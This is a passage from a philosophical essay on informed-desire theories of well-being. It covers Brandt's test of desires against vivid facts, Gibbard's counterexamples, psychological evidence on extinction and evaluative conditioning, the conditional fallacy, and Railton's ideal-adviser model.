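5. So there is no single reaction for Brandt's definition to use.

The second premise seems hard to deny. The third is a psychological claim, and research on judgement gives it some support. *Does Evidence Presentation Format Affect Judgment?* describes an experiment in which people estimated runners' marathon times from their ages, past performances, training and motivation. The researchers presented this information in eight ways, including a table, a short text, a longer story about the runner's life and several kinds of bar graph. The format affected how accurate the estimates were and how people used the different kinds of information. The support is indirect because the experiment tested estimates, not desires. But a coach who wants a runner on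 her team because she thinks he is fast might well want a different runner after reading the stories than after reading the table.

A defender of Brandt is more likely to resist the fourth premise, perhaps by replying that we should choose the most accurate representation. Accuracy does rule out some representations, such as a photograph of an exceptionally damaged lung captioned as typical. But it can't settle the choice between an honest photograph and a correct statistic, because both are accurate. The smoker learns his chances of getting the disease from the statistic and what it does to a body from the photograph.

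In the marathon experiment, the researchers could rank the formats by how close each one brought people to the runners' actual finishing times. A desire has no equivalent of a finishing time unless there is already a right answer about what to want, which is Enoch's point about the watch. Brandt could not rely on such an answer, since he meant the test to supply it.

He might instead use understanding as the measure, since we can find out which format people understand best without deciding what they should want. In a field experiment with 206 participants, *Risk Comprehension and Judgments of Statistical Evidentiary Appeals* (2005) compared verbal and visual presentations of statistics about how several variables were related, and found that people understood the verbal versions better. If that holds for the risks of smoking, then under a test based on understanding the smoker would get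 a clear paragraph and perhaps no photograph. But it is then unclear why Brandt should ask for vividness at all, since Sidgwick's champagne drinker already understood perfectly well what the champagne would do to him.

The other natural suggestion is to use the most complete representation, with words, figures and images together, but then we have to decide how vivid to make each part. Hubin illustrates Brandt's test with the desire to have children, which might not survive repeated thoughts of dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles. He adds that "there is something that could be said on the other side". Even if the prospective parent includes everything on that side too, a dirty nappy is much easier to picture than being friends with a daughter thirty years from now.

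Brandt's answer was to present everything to the mind as vividly and *equally* as possible. But if a week of colic is as vivid as decades of affection, the week will probably have too much influence. Making each fact vivid in proportion to how long its effects last or how likely they are would avoid any judgement of value, but it would give a year of mild boredom more weight than the hour in which someone learns that a friend has died. Ideally, each fact would be vivid in proportion to its importance, but that requires a view about what is important.

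Velleman's argument has little force when every accurate representation of the facts would have the same effect on a desire. The thirsty woman will put down the glass of bleach whether she reads the label or imagines the burning. The argument has much more force for desires that people would keep after reading the figures but lose after picturing the facts vividly, which are the desires for which Brandt needed vividness.

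### The diner and the civil servant

Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that even if we knew how vivid to make the facts, they might change a desire without counting against it. In one of his examples, a person who likes eating in company would be too disgusted to do so if he vividly imagined what was going on inside the other diners' bodies. In another, an honest civil servant would become corrupt if he vividly imagined what he could do with the bribes.

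Both men would be thinking about true facts. Yet by Brandt's definition, the diner's pleasure in company is irrational because it would not survive cognitive psychotherapy. The civil servant's desire for bribes is rational because the procedure would produce it.

One could reply that the civil servant has stopped too early, because he also has to think about prison and the people he would cheat, which might make him honest again. But it might not, especially if he can picture exactly the house the money would buy, while the harm is spread thinly over thousands of strangers. An egoist could also deny that this is a counterexample, because the civil servant might be better off corrupt. The case is most awkward for someone like Brandt, who wanted to use rational desires to support a moral code.

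The diner's case is clearer because his taste harms nobody and so raises no moral question. He already knows in outline how digestion works, and the details do not make his friends any less funny or the food any worse than he thought.

Gibbard's examples show that thinking about a fact can *cause* a desire to fade even when the fact is not a *reason* against it. To be a reason, the fact has to bear on whether the thing is worth wanting, or at least on whether it is what the person took it to be. A fact can also be both a cause and a reason. If the diner discovered that his friends despised him and came only for the wine, he would probably lose his wish to dine with them, and he would have a good reason to.

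The distinction is easy to overlook when cause and reason go together. Hubin describes an investor who wants shares in a company called Megamotors because she expects to make money, but the price is about to crash. She would lose the desire if she knew this, and she should not buy. But buying is a mistake because it would lose her money, which is what she cares about, not because her desire would fade.

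Sennett reaches a similar problem from psychology, since facts can change desires but so can drugs, behaviour modification and psychoanalysis. Brandt took the effect of facts to show that desires are open to rational criticism. A pharmacologist could equally take the effect of drugs to show that desires are reactions of neurons, only accidentally connected with information. Drugs can change beliefs too, but we can say that they disrupt the way people normally form beliefs, whereas evidence is part of that normal process. Sennett sees no readily available argument that facts change desires in the normal way rather than simply disrupting them. In the diner's case, the mental image seems to work much as a drug that causes nausea might.

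Brandt's learning theory gives him part of an answer, since some desires do depend on a misleading association. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes an adult who learned in infancy to associate condensed milk with being cared for, and who now craves it so much that she neglects friendship and other sources of emotional support. When she notices that condensed milk is not the only source of comfort, she learns a fact directly relevant to her craving. Still, Piper thinks Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation and has at most a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. The diner is a problem even for that modest claim, because he was healthy until he started the procedure.

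### Counting only the changes that respond to content

An obvious repair is to count a change only if the person is responding to the content of the fact. Egonsson draws a distinction, based on comments by Ingmar Persson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, that helps explain this. Two people learn that a computer program composed a piece of music. One has listened to it closely, but its qualities no longer seem beautiful to him now that he knows no human wrote it. The other is so prejudiced against computer music that he won't give the piece the attention it needs. Neither enjoys it, though both have the same true information. But the attentive listener's reasons for finding the piece beautiful depend on a human having written it, while the prejudiced listener's belief merely stops him from hearing the piece's qualities.

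The repaired test would count only the attentive listener's change. The diner is more like the prejudiced listener, because disgust keeps him from enjoying company that is as good as before.

To apply this without evaluative terms, Brandt would need a neutral way to recognise a response to content. Velleman's observation about formats suggests one. The content is whatever the words, the image and the figures have in common, so perhaps a change in desire should count only if it would happen with all of them. That works for the diner, who can read a sentence about digestion and carry on eating. But a squeamish man may go off tripe just from reading the words "stomach lining", and someone as insecure as the woman in Hubin's example might be as upset by a written list of her partner's thoughts as by vivid scenes of them. The proposal also excludes too much. Sidgwick's champagne drinker is moved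 only when he feels the hangover in advance, and that seems an appropriate response to what a hangover is like.

We could also ask the person what he makes of the change. Lewis thought that to value something is to want to want it, so he asked what people would want to want after imagining it fully. The diner may be disgusted and still wish he could enjoy dinner with his friends, in which case their company remains a value for him. This is an advantage over Brandt's version. But the civil servant, once he has pictured the house, may be glad to be rid of his scruples, and vivid images can presumably disturb what people want to want as easily as what they want. Sobel also mentions an objection from the philosopher Michael Smith, who argued that Humeans have no rationale for appealing to second-order desires instead of to whichever desire is stronger.

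The remaining option is to say that a desire fails only if the facts give the person a reason to lose it. This is close to Hubin's view that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive. It gives the right verdicts on the examples, but "reason" and "should" are the kind of terms Brandt wanted to avoid. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt was trying to escape a standard criticism of Rawls, which is that the conditions under which Rawls's imagined parties choose principles of justice already favour a liberal democratic view. If Brandt has to say which facts count against which desires, his critics can make the same complaint about him.

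Other full-information accounts have a similar problem. Shemmer suggests that philosophers since Hobbes have based what is good on what people desire because they had lost hope of finding an independent account of goodness. A philosopher who uses such an account to decide which changes count has less need to consult people's desires.

Piper is less worried about values in the test. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that Brandt had already ranked reflection and self-scrutiny above intuition and spontaneity, and treats this as harmless because people need to share that much to have a rational discussion. That seems right about a preference for reflection, which leaves open what someone will want after reflecting. But a rule that digestion is no reason to avoid a dinner party partly decides in advance what they will want.

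Anyone who uses the test only as evidence of what is good can accept this repair and disregard the diner's disgust, as a doctor disregards a reading from a faulty thermometer. The repair is not open to someone who wants the test to define "good" in purely psychological terms. Gibbard gave up the search for such a definition. On his view, to call a desire rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it, not to predict what vivid information would do to it. He can therefore call the diner's pleasure rational while agreeing that a vivid anatomy lesson would ruin it.

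## Whether exposure to facts changes desires in practice

Brandt defined a rational desire by how a person would react to the facts, and that is a question for psychology. Unlike Gibbard, he therefore could not ignore how a vivid anatomy lesson affects an appetite. He knew that the psychology of the 1970s might not last. Sennett quotes his promise to state explicitly "the psychological generalizations" he relied on, and his hope that readers could use later theories in the same way if these needed changing. As early as 1983, Daniels suspected that the learning theory behind Brandt's procedure was only part of an adequate one.

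Brandt relied heavily on extinction, as in the case of the woman whose parents disapproved of play. Experiments can show whether a response weakened by extinction stays weak, and whether likes and dislikes respond to extinction as fears do.

### Extinction and the return of old responses

A typical experiment on people uses pictures of coloured lamps. One colour comes with an electric shock, and the participant soon begins to sweat slightly when it appears. The researcher then shows the lamps repeatedly without the shock until the response fades. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, reviewed 242 studies of what happens next. On the usual view, which owes much to the psychologist Mark Bouton, the participant keeps the fear memory and acquires a second, competing memory of the lamp without the shock.

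The main evidence for this view is that the response can come back even if the lamp and the shock never occur together again:

- In spontaneous recovery, it returns after some time has passed.
- In renewal, it returns when the person meets the lamp in a different setting from the one where extinction took place.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the person has received a shock on its own.

According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, researchers have found renewal after learning with rewards as well as threats, and in humans, rodents and pigeons. In the most common design, the subject learns the response in one place, goes through extinction in another, and then returns to the first. The woman who dislikes play would be in the same position if she lost her aversion in her own flat and then visited her parents.

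Much of a fear response can return after extinction. *Fear conditioning is preserved in very preterm-born young adults* compared responses to a cue that had gone through extinction with responses to one that had not. At the start of the later test, participants' responses to the two cues did not differ significantly, though the fear faded again as the test went on.

Anderson and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the studies differed too much in design. They tentatively conclude that fear returns most strongly about a day after extinction. In one experiment with 80 people, fear had returned after a day and was weaker but still detectable at four weeks. The pattern varies, though. In another experiment, with 87 people, much more fear returned after a week than on the same day.

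A desire can also return because its replacement has failed. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes resurgence, in which an extinguished behaviour comes back when a newer one stops being rewarded. If Martin gives up hoarding money because he enjoys visiting his sister, he might start again after a quarrel with her.

So we need to know when and where a desire "survived" the facts or was "extinguished" by them. Brandt has a partial answer, because his definition concerns what happens while the person has the facts vividly in mind. If the woman's aversion returns at her parents' house but fades again once she goes over the facts there, it is still irrational. But Brandt did not specify which place counts if the aversion always fades in her flat and never at her parents' house, even though the facts are the same in both.

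Some of these returns of fear may be less irrational than they look. A participant who has seen the lamp without a shock in one room cannot be sure the next room is safe, so a little caution is sensible. Brandt's subject, however, knows that nobody will punish her for playing, wherever she is. It is unclear how much such knowledge helps. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of 30 people in which instructions to reinterpret the situation during extinction kept fear low for 30 days (η² = 0.10, or about a tenth of the variation in results). Other researchers tested 190 people across several studies and found that reinterpretation made no difference after a week.

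Researchers have had some success in making extinction last. Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, found less renewal when college students received a reminder of extinction in the new setting. Anderson and colleagues report a study of 219 people in which a single reminder of the feared item ten minutes before extinction made the results last better. The advantage was small (η² = 0.04) but held for three months. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* reports that rats also show less reinstatement if extinction is gradual. How well extinction lasts may therefore depend on details such as reminders and pacing, which Brandt's call for repetition, vividness and a suitable time leaves open.

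### Acquired likes and dislikes

Fear of a shock is partly an expectation that the shock will come. An intrinsic desire is closer to a liking than to this kind of fear. To study how people acquire likings, psychologists show them something neutral, such as an unfamiliar logo, together with something pleasant or unpleasant. People tend to start liking or disliking the logo accordingly, an effect called evaluative conditioning.

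Established attitudes are hard to change through new pairings. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines 505 effects from 23,845 people in studies that used such pairings to change attitudes or behaviour. The average effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation (Hedges's g = 0.21) and was smaller on delayed tests. There were some signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller still. Brandt's counterconditioning also depends on new pairings, so it would presumably face the same difficulty.

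Extinction may have even less effect. *Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of evaluative conditioning* (2020) reports two experiments with 2,181 people in total. After seeing the items without their earlier pairings, people reported weaker likes and dislikes, but only if they had also rated something beforehand. The experiments found no change on the Implicit Association Test, which infers liking from how quickly people sort words and pictures. The exposure may have changed what people said without changing how much they liked the items.

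*The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* pools seven experiments and includes likes that people acquired through their own responses, a process closer to the operant conditioning that Noggle thought more likely to implant desires. There was again little evidence that extinction reduced the likes. Reversing the pairings did lower people's ratings in the one experiment that tried it on likes of this kind.

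These results broadly support Baeyens et al. (1988), who found that extinction had no effect on acquired likes and dislikes, which were still present two months later. But Vanaelst, Spruyt and colleagues, in *Extinction of likes and dislikes*, cite a 2003 experiment in which people came to dislike an item that preceded a shock, and their ratings returned to neutral during extinction.

Vanaelst and colleagues suspected that the outcome depends on what people attend to. They showed 96 students striped patches that differed in the number and angle of their stripes. For some students, the number of stripes predicted whether a pleasant or an unpleasant picture would follow, and for the others the angle did. The students then saw the patches without the pictures. One group sorted them by the feature that had predicted the pictures, another by the other feature, and a third by whether the patches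 seemed positive or negative. The acquired likes and dislikes weakened significantly only in the group that sorted by the feature that had not predicted the pictures (d = 0.43, a modest effect), and they grew slightly in the group that judged the patches as positive or negative.

They suggest that each time someone reacts to a thing as pleasant, the reaction confirms that the thing is pleasant. This would be awkward for Brandt, whose procedure requires the person to confront a desire while it is active and watch whether she still feels it. Paying attention to how attractive something is might help keep it attractive. The evidence is thin, though, because the group that showed the effect had only 28 students, and an indirect measure of liking showed only a trend in the same direction.

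Brandt could fairly object that seeing a logo alone is a poor substitute for learning that one's liking rests on a mistake. *The effect of irrelevant pairings on evaluative responses* (2024) reports three experiments with 1,052 people in which researchers did tell participants that the things they saw together had nothing to do with each other. This reduced the acquired likes and dislikes but did not remove them. These likes and dislikes also persisted when participants tried to resist the pairings' influence and when they received better information about the items.

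Corrections may also wear off. *Transparent Reporting and Explanation of Deviations from the Preregistrations*, the supplement to a set of experiments, describes how researchers showed people logos of water brands beside pleasant or unpleasant pictures. They told participants that some of the pictures gave a false impression and that they should reverse it. The researchers then estimated how much this information and the pairings themselves each influenced people's ratings. Over 24 hours, the influence of the information declined in both experiments that measured it (partial η² = .34 and .14), while the influence of the pairings did not decline significantly in either.

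A preference can also persist after we correct a false belief about where it came from. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people rated faces more highly after supposedly choosing them, although they had already learned that the choices were random. Beliefs seem easier to correct. In *Debriefing works*, people who had read fake news stories believed them less a week after researchers explained that the stories were false, even if they still remembered them. Hume expected a passion to yield as soon as we see our mistake, but in these experiments people kept some of the liking after largely giving up the mistaken belief.

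Wanting a career or a marriage is very different from liking a striped patch. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, lists the relevance of such findings to everyday life among the most important open questions. Associations built up over a lifetime may be harder to undo than those formed in twenty minutes. But people can usually give reasons for wanting a career, which may make that desire more responsive to argument than a liking for a logo.

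### How cognitive therapy works

Brandt also drew on evidence from therapy. The dominant form today is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which therapists help patients identify distorted beliefs and replace them with more accurate ones. Leder, in *Know Thyself?*, accepts that CBT is clearly effective for a wide range of problems. But Brandt needs it to work by correcting beliefs, and a therapy can be effective for other reasons. To show that correcting beliefs is what helps, researchers look for cases in which beliefs change first and symptoms improve afterwards.

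The recent results are mixed. *Assessing the Impact of Metacognitive Therapy on OCD Severity and Beliefs* reports a randomised trial of a therapy that targets patients' beliefs about their own thoughts. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who received it improved more than those who had the usual treatment, and also lost more of the problematic beliefs. But when the researchers controlled for earlier beliefs and symptoms, their beliefs at the end of treatment did not predict their symptoms six months later.

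The treatment in *Breaking the sleep tunnel* was closer to what Brandt had in mind, because it was a single information session about sleep. People whose beliefs about sleep changed more also tended to show larger changes in insomnia (r = 0.56). The researchers had predicted that an immediate shift in outlook would change people's beliefs and that this would improve their sleep, but their data did not support that sequence. The correlation may instead arise because people who sleep better worry less about sleep.

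The evidence from adolescents is more favourable. *Mediators of outcome in adolescent psychotherapy and their implications for theories*, a systematic review, counts 80 tests of whether changes in thinking explained the benefits of therapy, of which 57 (71%) were significant. The count does not show how large the effects were, and it includes changes such as greater self-esteem, which need not involve correcting a mistake. *Investigating dysfunctional cognition change as a putative mechanism of CBT*, the plan for a larger analysis, describes the evidence in young people as "mixed and underpowered".

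Sometimes changes in behaviour seem to matter more than changes in belief. *Reflections on the CODES trial for adults with dissociative seizures* attributes part of the benefit of CBT to patients avoiding fewer situations and becoming less anxious and depressed. The therapy did not improve the beliefs about emotions that the researchers measured.

Leder doubts that therapists correct the beliefs they claim to correct. In a common technique, the therapist keeps asking what a thought means to the patient. In one example, a patient starts with the thought that she should have a date on Saturday night and ends by saying that she will always be alone. Leder suspects that patients often construct such beliefs in response to the questions, and that the therapy imposes order on their thoughts without finding the cause of their distress. Defenders of CBT reply that any therapy that works must be changing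 beliefs, whether or not that is its aim. This assumes that the beliefs were causing the trouble, which Leder disputes.

None of these trials measured an intrinsic desire, so they bear on Brandt's theory only indirectly. They also do not show whether imagining the facts would be enough without relaxation, praise or a respected therapist, all of which Brandt excluded. Laboratory extinction works without relaxation, which is mildly encouraging, but participants there see the actual lamp rather than imagine it. *Long-Term Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Depression Prevention* randomly assigned students to 32 combinations of five components of therapy. Researchers could settle the question with a similar trial that combined imagined exposure with each of the elements Brandt excluded, or with none of them.

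### Brandt's mechanism and the informed self

The evidence does not rule out Brandt's mechanism, but it supports it much less than he hoped. Extinction often leaves the old association in place, and acquired likes can persist after people learn that the pairing meant nothing. Brandt's definition still counts such desires as rational. But then the alcoholic's craving is not a rare exception, and many desires that arose in one of his four mistaken ways may pass the test. This also makes it harder for him to predict that benevolence would pass and selfishness would not.

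If exposure to facts fails to change desires, that is less of a problem for Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton, because they do not have to claim that repeating facts to actual people would give those people the desires of a fully informed person. If Martin goes on hoarding after months of reflection, a defender of Railton can say that Martin falls short of his informed self, and that his hoarding does not change what his informed self would want.

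This defence makes it harder to know what an informed self would want, because the reactions of actual people are our main evidence. Also, if the informed self is Martin with his psychology intact and more facts added, he keeps his childhood associations, and the findings about extinction apply to him too. A philosopher could stipulate that the associations are gone, but would then need a way to tell which of them Martin ought to lose. Brandt faced the same problem with the diner's disgust.

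### Judging a claim that a desire would not survive

The claim that a desire would not persist after exposure to the facts is a testable prediction. The waiting times below come from studies of fears and simple likes, so they are best treated as minimums.

- Measure the desire itself, and in more than one way. Martin could rate how much he enjoys watching his balance grow, but he should also see what he does when spending is easy and nobody is watching. Different measures often disagree. In *The effect of gradual extinction training*, for example, people in a new setting again expected a shock, but their skin response did not return. It is also important to decide in advance how much weakening will count. Anderson and colleagues warn that researchers can calculate the persistence of extinction in several ways, which makes their results harder to replicate.

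- Wait at least a day, then test again after a week and after two months. A test straight after the procedure will miss spontaneous recovery, and a correction can lose some of its influence overnight. The desire may also return after a later reminder, so for Martin it would be worth testing again after an unexpected bill.

- Test in at least three settings: where the person went over the facts, where the desire first arose, and somewhere new. If the desire is gone in only one of them, the claim should be limited to that setting.

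- Compare the result with what would have happened anyway. One person can use a second desire of similar strength that she leaves alone. For a claim about people in general, researchers should randomly assign some participants to the relevant facts, some to equally vivid material that has no bearing on the desire, and some to neither. If Martin's desire to hoard fades as much when he pictures a surgical operation as when he pictures his savings, the facts about his savings did not weaken it.

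## Whether to follow the informed self's wants or its advice

A fully informed Martin has nothing left to find out, so he is a poor guide to some of the actual Martin's wants. Suppose Martin has decided to see a film with his sister and wants to look up when it starts. This is a sensible want, but his informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up. If Martin's good is whatever his informed self wants, looking up the time does nothing for him, even though he may miss part of the film if he doesn't.

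Brandt could set this case aside, because he tested only intrinsic desires and hardly anyone looks up film times for their own sake. But curiosity can be intrinsic. Ruth, halfway through a detective novel, wants to know who the murderer is just for the sake of knowing. The name is available information, since it is on the last page, and it is relevant, since learning it will end her desire. Her curiosity is therefore irrational on Brandt's definition. Yet learning the name ends her curiosity by satisfying it, not by showing that she was wrong to wonder.

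### The conditional fallacy

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name from a 1978 paper by Shope. People commit it when they define something by what would happen under a certain condition, without noticing that the condition would change the thing itself. For example, we might define a sleeping person as one who would say yes if we asked whether she was asleep. The question would wake most sleepers, so hardly anyone would count as asleep under this definition.

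The simplest account of informed desire has the same structure:

> A has a reason to do X if and only if A would be motivated to do X if A were fully informed and fully rational.

Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, uses "naïve subjectivism" for the view that a person has a reason to do something only if they would be motivated to do it if fully informed. But a fully informed person can't be motivated to gather information, so the view implies that no one has a reason to find anything out.

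Making someone more rational causes similar trouble. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses an example that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would want to walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent, so she had better leave the court and calm down.

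Experience can also remove a desire without discrediting it. Robertson borrows Sobel's example of a food that tastes so unusual that people are glad to have tried it once but never want it again. Someone who has not tried it has a reason to try it, but the informed self, who already knows the taste, has no such reason. Sobel calls such reasons "fragile" because they disappear as the person becomes ideally informed.

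### Railton's advice model

The usual repair is to ask the informed self for advice instead of copying what it wants. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his body, mind, history and circumstances and about the laws of nature. The resulting person, A+, also makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. "We now ask A+ to tell us not what he currently wants", Railton writes, but what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual situation. A+ wants no more information for himself, but he might well want some if he were in A's place.

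Railton's main example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often can't detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and he also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if Lonnie stayed dehydrated. Whether or not he is thirsty himself, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place.

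According to Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would give this advice. Railton compares this to an ideally informed person who gives a one in five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physics explains her estimate, not the other way round. This brings Railton closer to Enoch's picture of a watch that keeps track of the time. But we pick out which of the countless facts about Lonnie bear on his good by asking which ones Lonnie-Plus would respond to, so it still matters what kind of adviser Lonnie-Plus is.

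People easily overlook the difference between wants and advice. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that an advanced AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* includes the criticism that someone who already knew something would not want to learn it. A commenter replies that nobody is asking the extrapolated selves "What do you want now?"

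Robertson suggests that an adviser may not need full information, because it is sometimes enough to know that the person is ignorant. For example, Martin's sister can tell him to look up the film times without knowing them herself.

Advice can bring back the conditional fallacy if the person has to hear it. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) describes Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and has an excellent reason to phone an old friend. But any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after even a short talk with an ideal adviser she would no longer want to phone. Hyun uses the example against Kate Manne's view that a person has a reason to do something only if reasoning with an ideal adviser would leave her somewhat motivated to do it. Railton's account avoids the problem because A+ only has to form a wish about A and never has to talk to A.

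### Three desires under both tests

The survival test and the advice model often agree, but either can support a desire that the other rejects. For the squash example in the table, suppose that the player shakes hands after every match and still wants to, underneath her anger.

| Desire | Survival test | Advice model |
|---|---|---|
| Lonnie wants milk to settle his stomach | Fails, because he learns that milk will make him worse | Against: he should want clear liquids |
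| Ruth wants to know who the murderer is | Fails, because once she knows there is nothing left to want | In favour: she should read on |
| The squash player wants to shake her opponent's hand | Passes, because she still wants to with all the facts in mind | Against: she should leave the court |

The result in Lonnie's case depends on describing his desire for milk as a wish for a cure. His craving for something familiar might survive full information, like the craving for cherry pie. Railton says only that Lonnie, once he knew the consequences, would no longer want his desire for milk to be effective.

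Ruth's case is a real failure of the survival test. The squash player's is not, because there is nothing wrong with wanting to shake hands, even though trying to do it just now would be a serious mistake. Brandt could agree, since he had a separate standard for actions.

### What the adviser has to be like

Shemmer questions the advice model's assumption that the adviser wishes the actual person well. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but nothing about what is good for the neighbour. An informed self could have the same attitude to the actual person. If it wanted a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for her, we would think it perverse rather than conclude that hard work was good for her.

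Railton's wording offers some protection, because A+ has to say what he would want if *he* were in A's place, which takes only ordinary concern for his own fate. But people also want things for themselves that are not for their own good. The woman who gives up her career to look after her brother might still want to make that sacrifice with full information, and her adviser would then recommend it. To rule this out, we could require the adviser to be benevolent. Shemmer objects that this is circular, since being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote her well-being, which is what the account was meant to define. This circularity is a problem for a definition of well-being, but not for someone who only wants to know what to do.

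Tubert offers the adviser a standard that does not mention well-being. It relies on a distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires, which is close to that between instrumental and intrinsic desires. If a woman wants to take the number 5 bus only to get to the beach, the adviser can correct her about where the bus goes. But the adviser has to accept her unmotivated wish for a day at the beach as part of her circumstances, along with the limits of what she can do.

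This is a sensible rule for advice, but it gives the adviser few grounds for criticizing an intrinsic desire. Tubert allows that some intrinsic desires rest on false beliefs, such as a wish for a round square, and says the adviser is unlikely to recommend acting on those. The adviser accepts the rest as they are. Martin's adviser would weigh his love of a growing balance against his wish to see his sister, without questioning that love.

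Zhuang describes a case in which it is hard to know what else the adviser could base its advice on. David, who is also miserable abroad, is about to listen to boring news on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. If he already loves music, the advice to go to the festival depends on a desire he has now. Zhuang objects that this makes David's good depend on his state of mind, whereas Railton wanted it to be independent of that. If only the informed David loves music, it is unclear why the festival would be good for the actual David, who feels nothing for music.

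Railton has a reasonable answer to the first point, because David's tastes are facts about him whatever anyone thinks of them. For the second, he can appeal to Lonnie's "ability to acquire certain new tastes", which Railton counts among the relevant facts. It then matters whether the actual David would come to enjoy the festival, not whether his informed self does. But an adviser who relies on this goes beyond David's present desires, and needs some reason to think the new taste would be worth acquiring.

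The adviser may also no longer be the same person. Suppose an informed self converts to a religion, a conversion consistent with the facts but not required by them, and then wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for her to follow this advice. Tubert's rule would prevent it, provided that none of her own desires supported the conversion. Even so, she might doubt that the adviser is really her, and so question why its advice should count, a worry raised by the philosopher Connie Rosati.

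### Better off dead

An adviser who wishes the person well may still judge her life too harshly by comparing it with the adviser's own. Railton conceded that A+ might be unable to set aside the desires that come from his own situation. Sobel argued in 1994 that this could lead to terrible advice. Someone who has known a far richer life might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after an accident that left us with severe mental damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Sobel objected that the adviser might recommend death only because her life compares badly with the adviser's, even if she is enjoying it. He did not deny that death may sometimes be the better outcome for a person.

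Yudkowsky replied that an adviser need not judge a person's life as a loss compared with its own. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. But experimenters can exploit this habit to lead people into circular preferences, so a consistent adviser would have to judge the outcomes themselves instead. Yudkowsky would then give the adviser an accurate model of the original person, so that it could predict how she would feel and see that a modest improvement might bring her great joy.

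This answers Sobel's objection if the adviser's low opinion of the person's life comes only from the contrast with its own. It also removes a way of judging that may matter to her. Martin might mind losing a family photograph much more than he would have enjoyed finding it, and this may simply be part of caring about his family. Tubert's rule offers a simpler protection, because most people want to go on living and the adviser would have to take that into account. But the rule does not help someone who has no strong wish either way and whose adviser misjudges how good her life is.

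### Shemmer's four readings

Shemmer's main objection is that the advice model does not make clear what the adviser wants. In one example, a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is actually bitter lemonade. He dislikes bitter lemonade, so his informed self wants him not to want the drink. Taken literally, this means wanting him to lose the desire on the spot, although he has learned nothing new. Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to wish such an inexplicable change of mind on someone, except in an emergency.

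Perhaps, then, the informed self should imagine the man with all its own information. He would have good reason to refuse the drink, but he would also be identical to his informed self, and the model was supposed to keep the two separate. Or the informed self could imagine only that the man knows what it wants for him. That would explain why he changes his mind, but the informed self would still have no standard for deciding what to want for him.

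Shemmer thinks the most promising reading adds such a standard. The informed self may want the man to have a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt it on learning of the advice. That requires a justification which he, or someone he has good reason to trust, could in principle understand. If the glass contained petrol, someone could provide that justification by showing him the evidence. Tastes are harder to justify. Suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and thinks it wonderful. Shemmer argues that unless this connects with something he already wants, the informed self has no justification to offer him.

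Even this reading conflicts with what most people think about well-being. Suppose a man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. A drama would have delighted him, so we would naturally say that it would have been better for him. But he wanted a good action film and this was one, so Shemmer holds that no information available beforehand could have justified a change in his desires. On this reading, a drama would not have been good for him. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the analysis or our intuitions.

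A defender could say that the man also wanted to enjoy his evening. Shemmer answers a similar point about ice cream by saying that desire accounts are supposed to explain what pleasure is, so they can't rely on it. That seems too strict, because wanting to enjoy oneself is an ordinary desire, and an account can include it without defining a person's good as enjoyment. Shemmer also argues that some experiences are impossible to verify. If the informed self reports that mango gives exactly the delight the man once got from a certain ice cream, neither the man nor anyone he trusts can check that the two experiences match.

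But something can probably be good for a person even if no one could justify it to him. Railton describes another dehydrated traveller, Tad, who happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. The liquids were good for Tad even if he chose them by luck. For the same reason, the literal reading may be less crazy than Shemmer suggests. We can want a friend to stop smoking without wanting him to stop for no reason, and without having any view about what will lead him to stop.

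Requiring the person to learn of the advice also raises Hyun's problem again. Another of his characters, Mrs. Prideful, becomes so depressed on meeting anyone far more rational than herself that she loses all her ordinary desires, including the desire to eat when she is hungry. A snack would still be good for her. An actual adviser has to consider how she will take the advice, but a theory of what is good for her should not make the snack's value depend on her reaction.

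### Choosing an action and keeping a value

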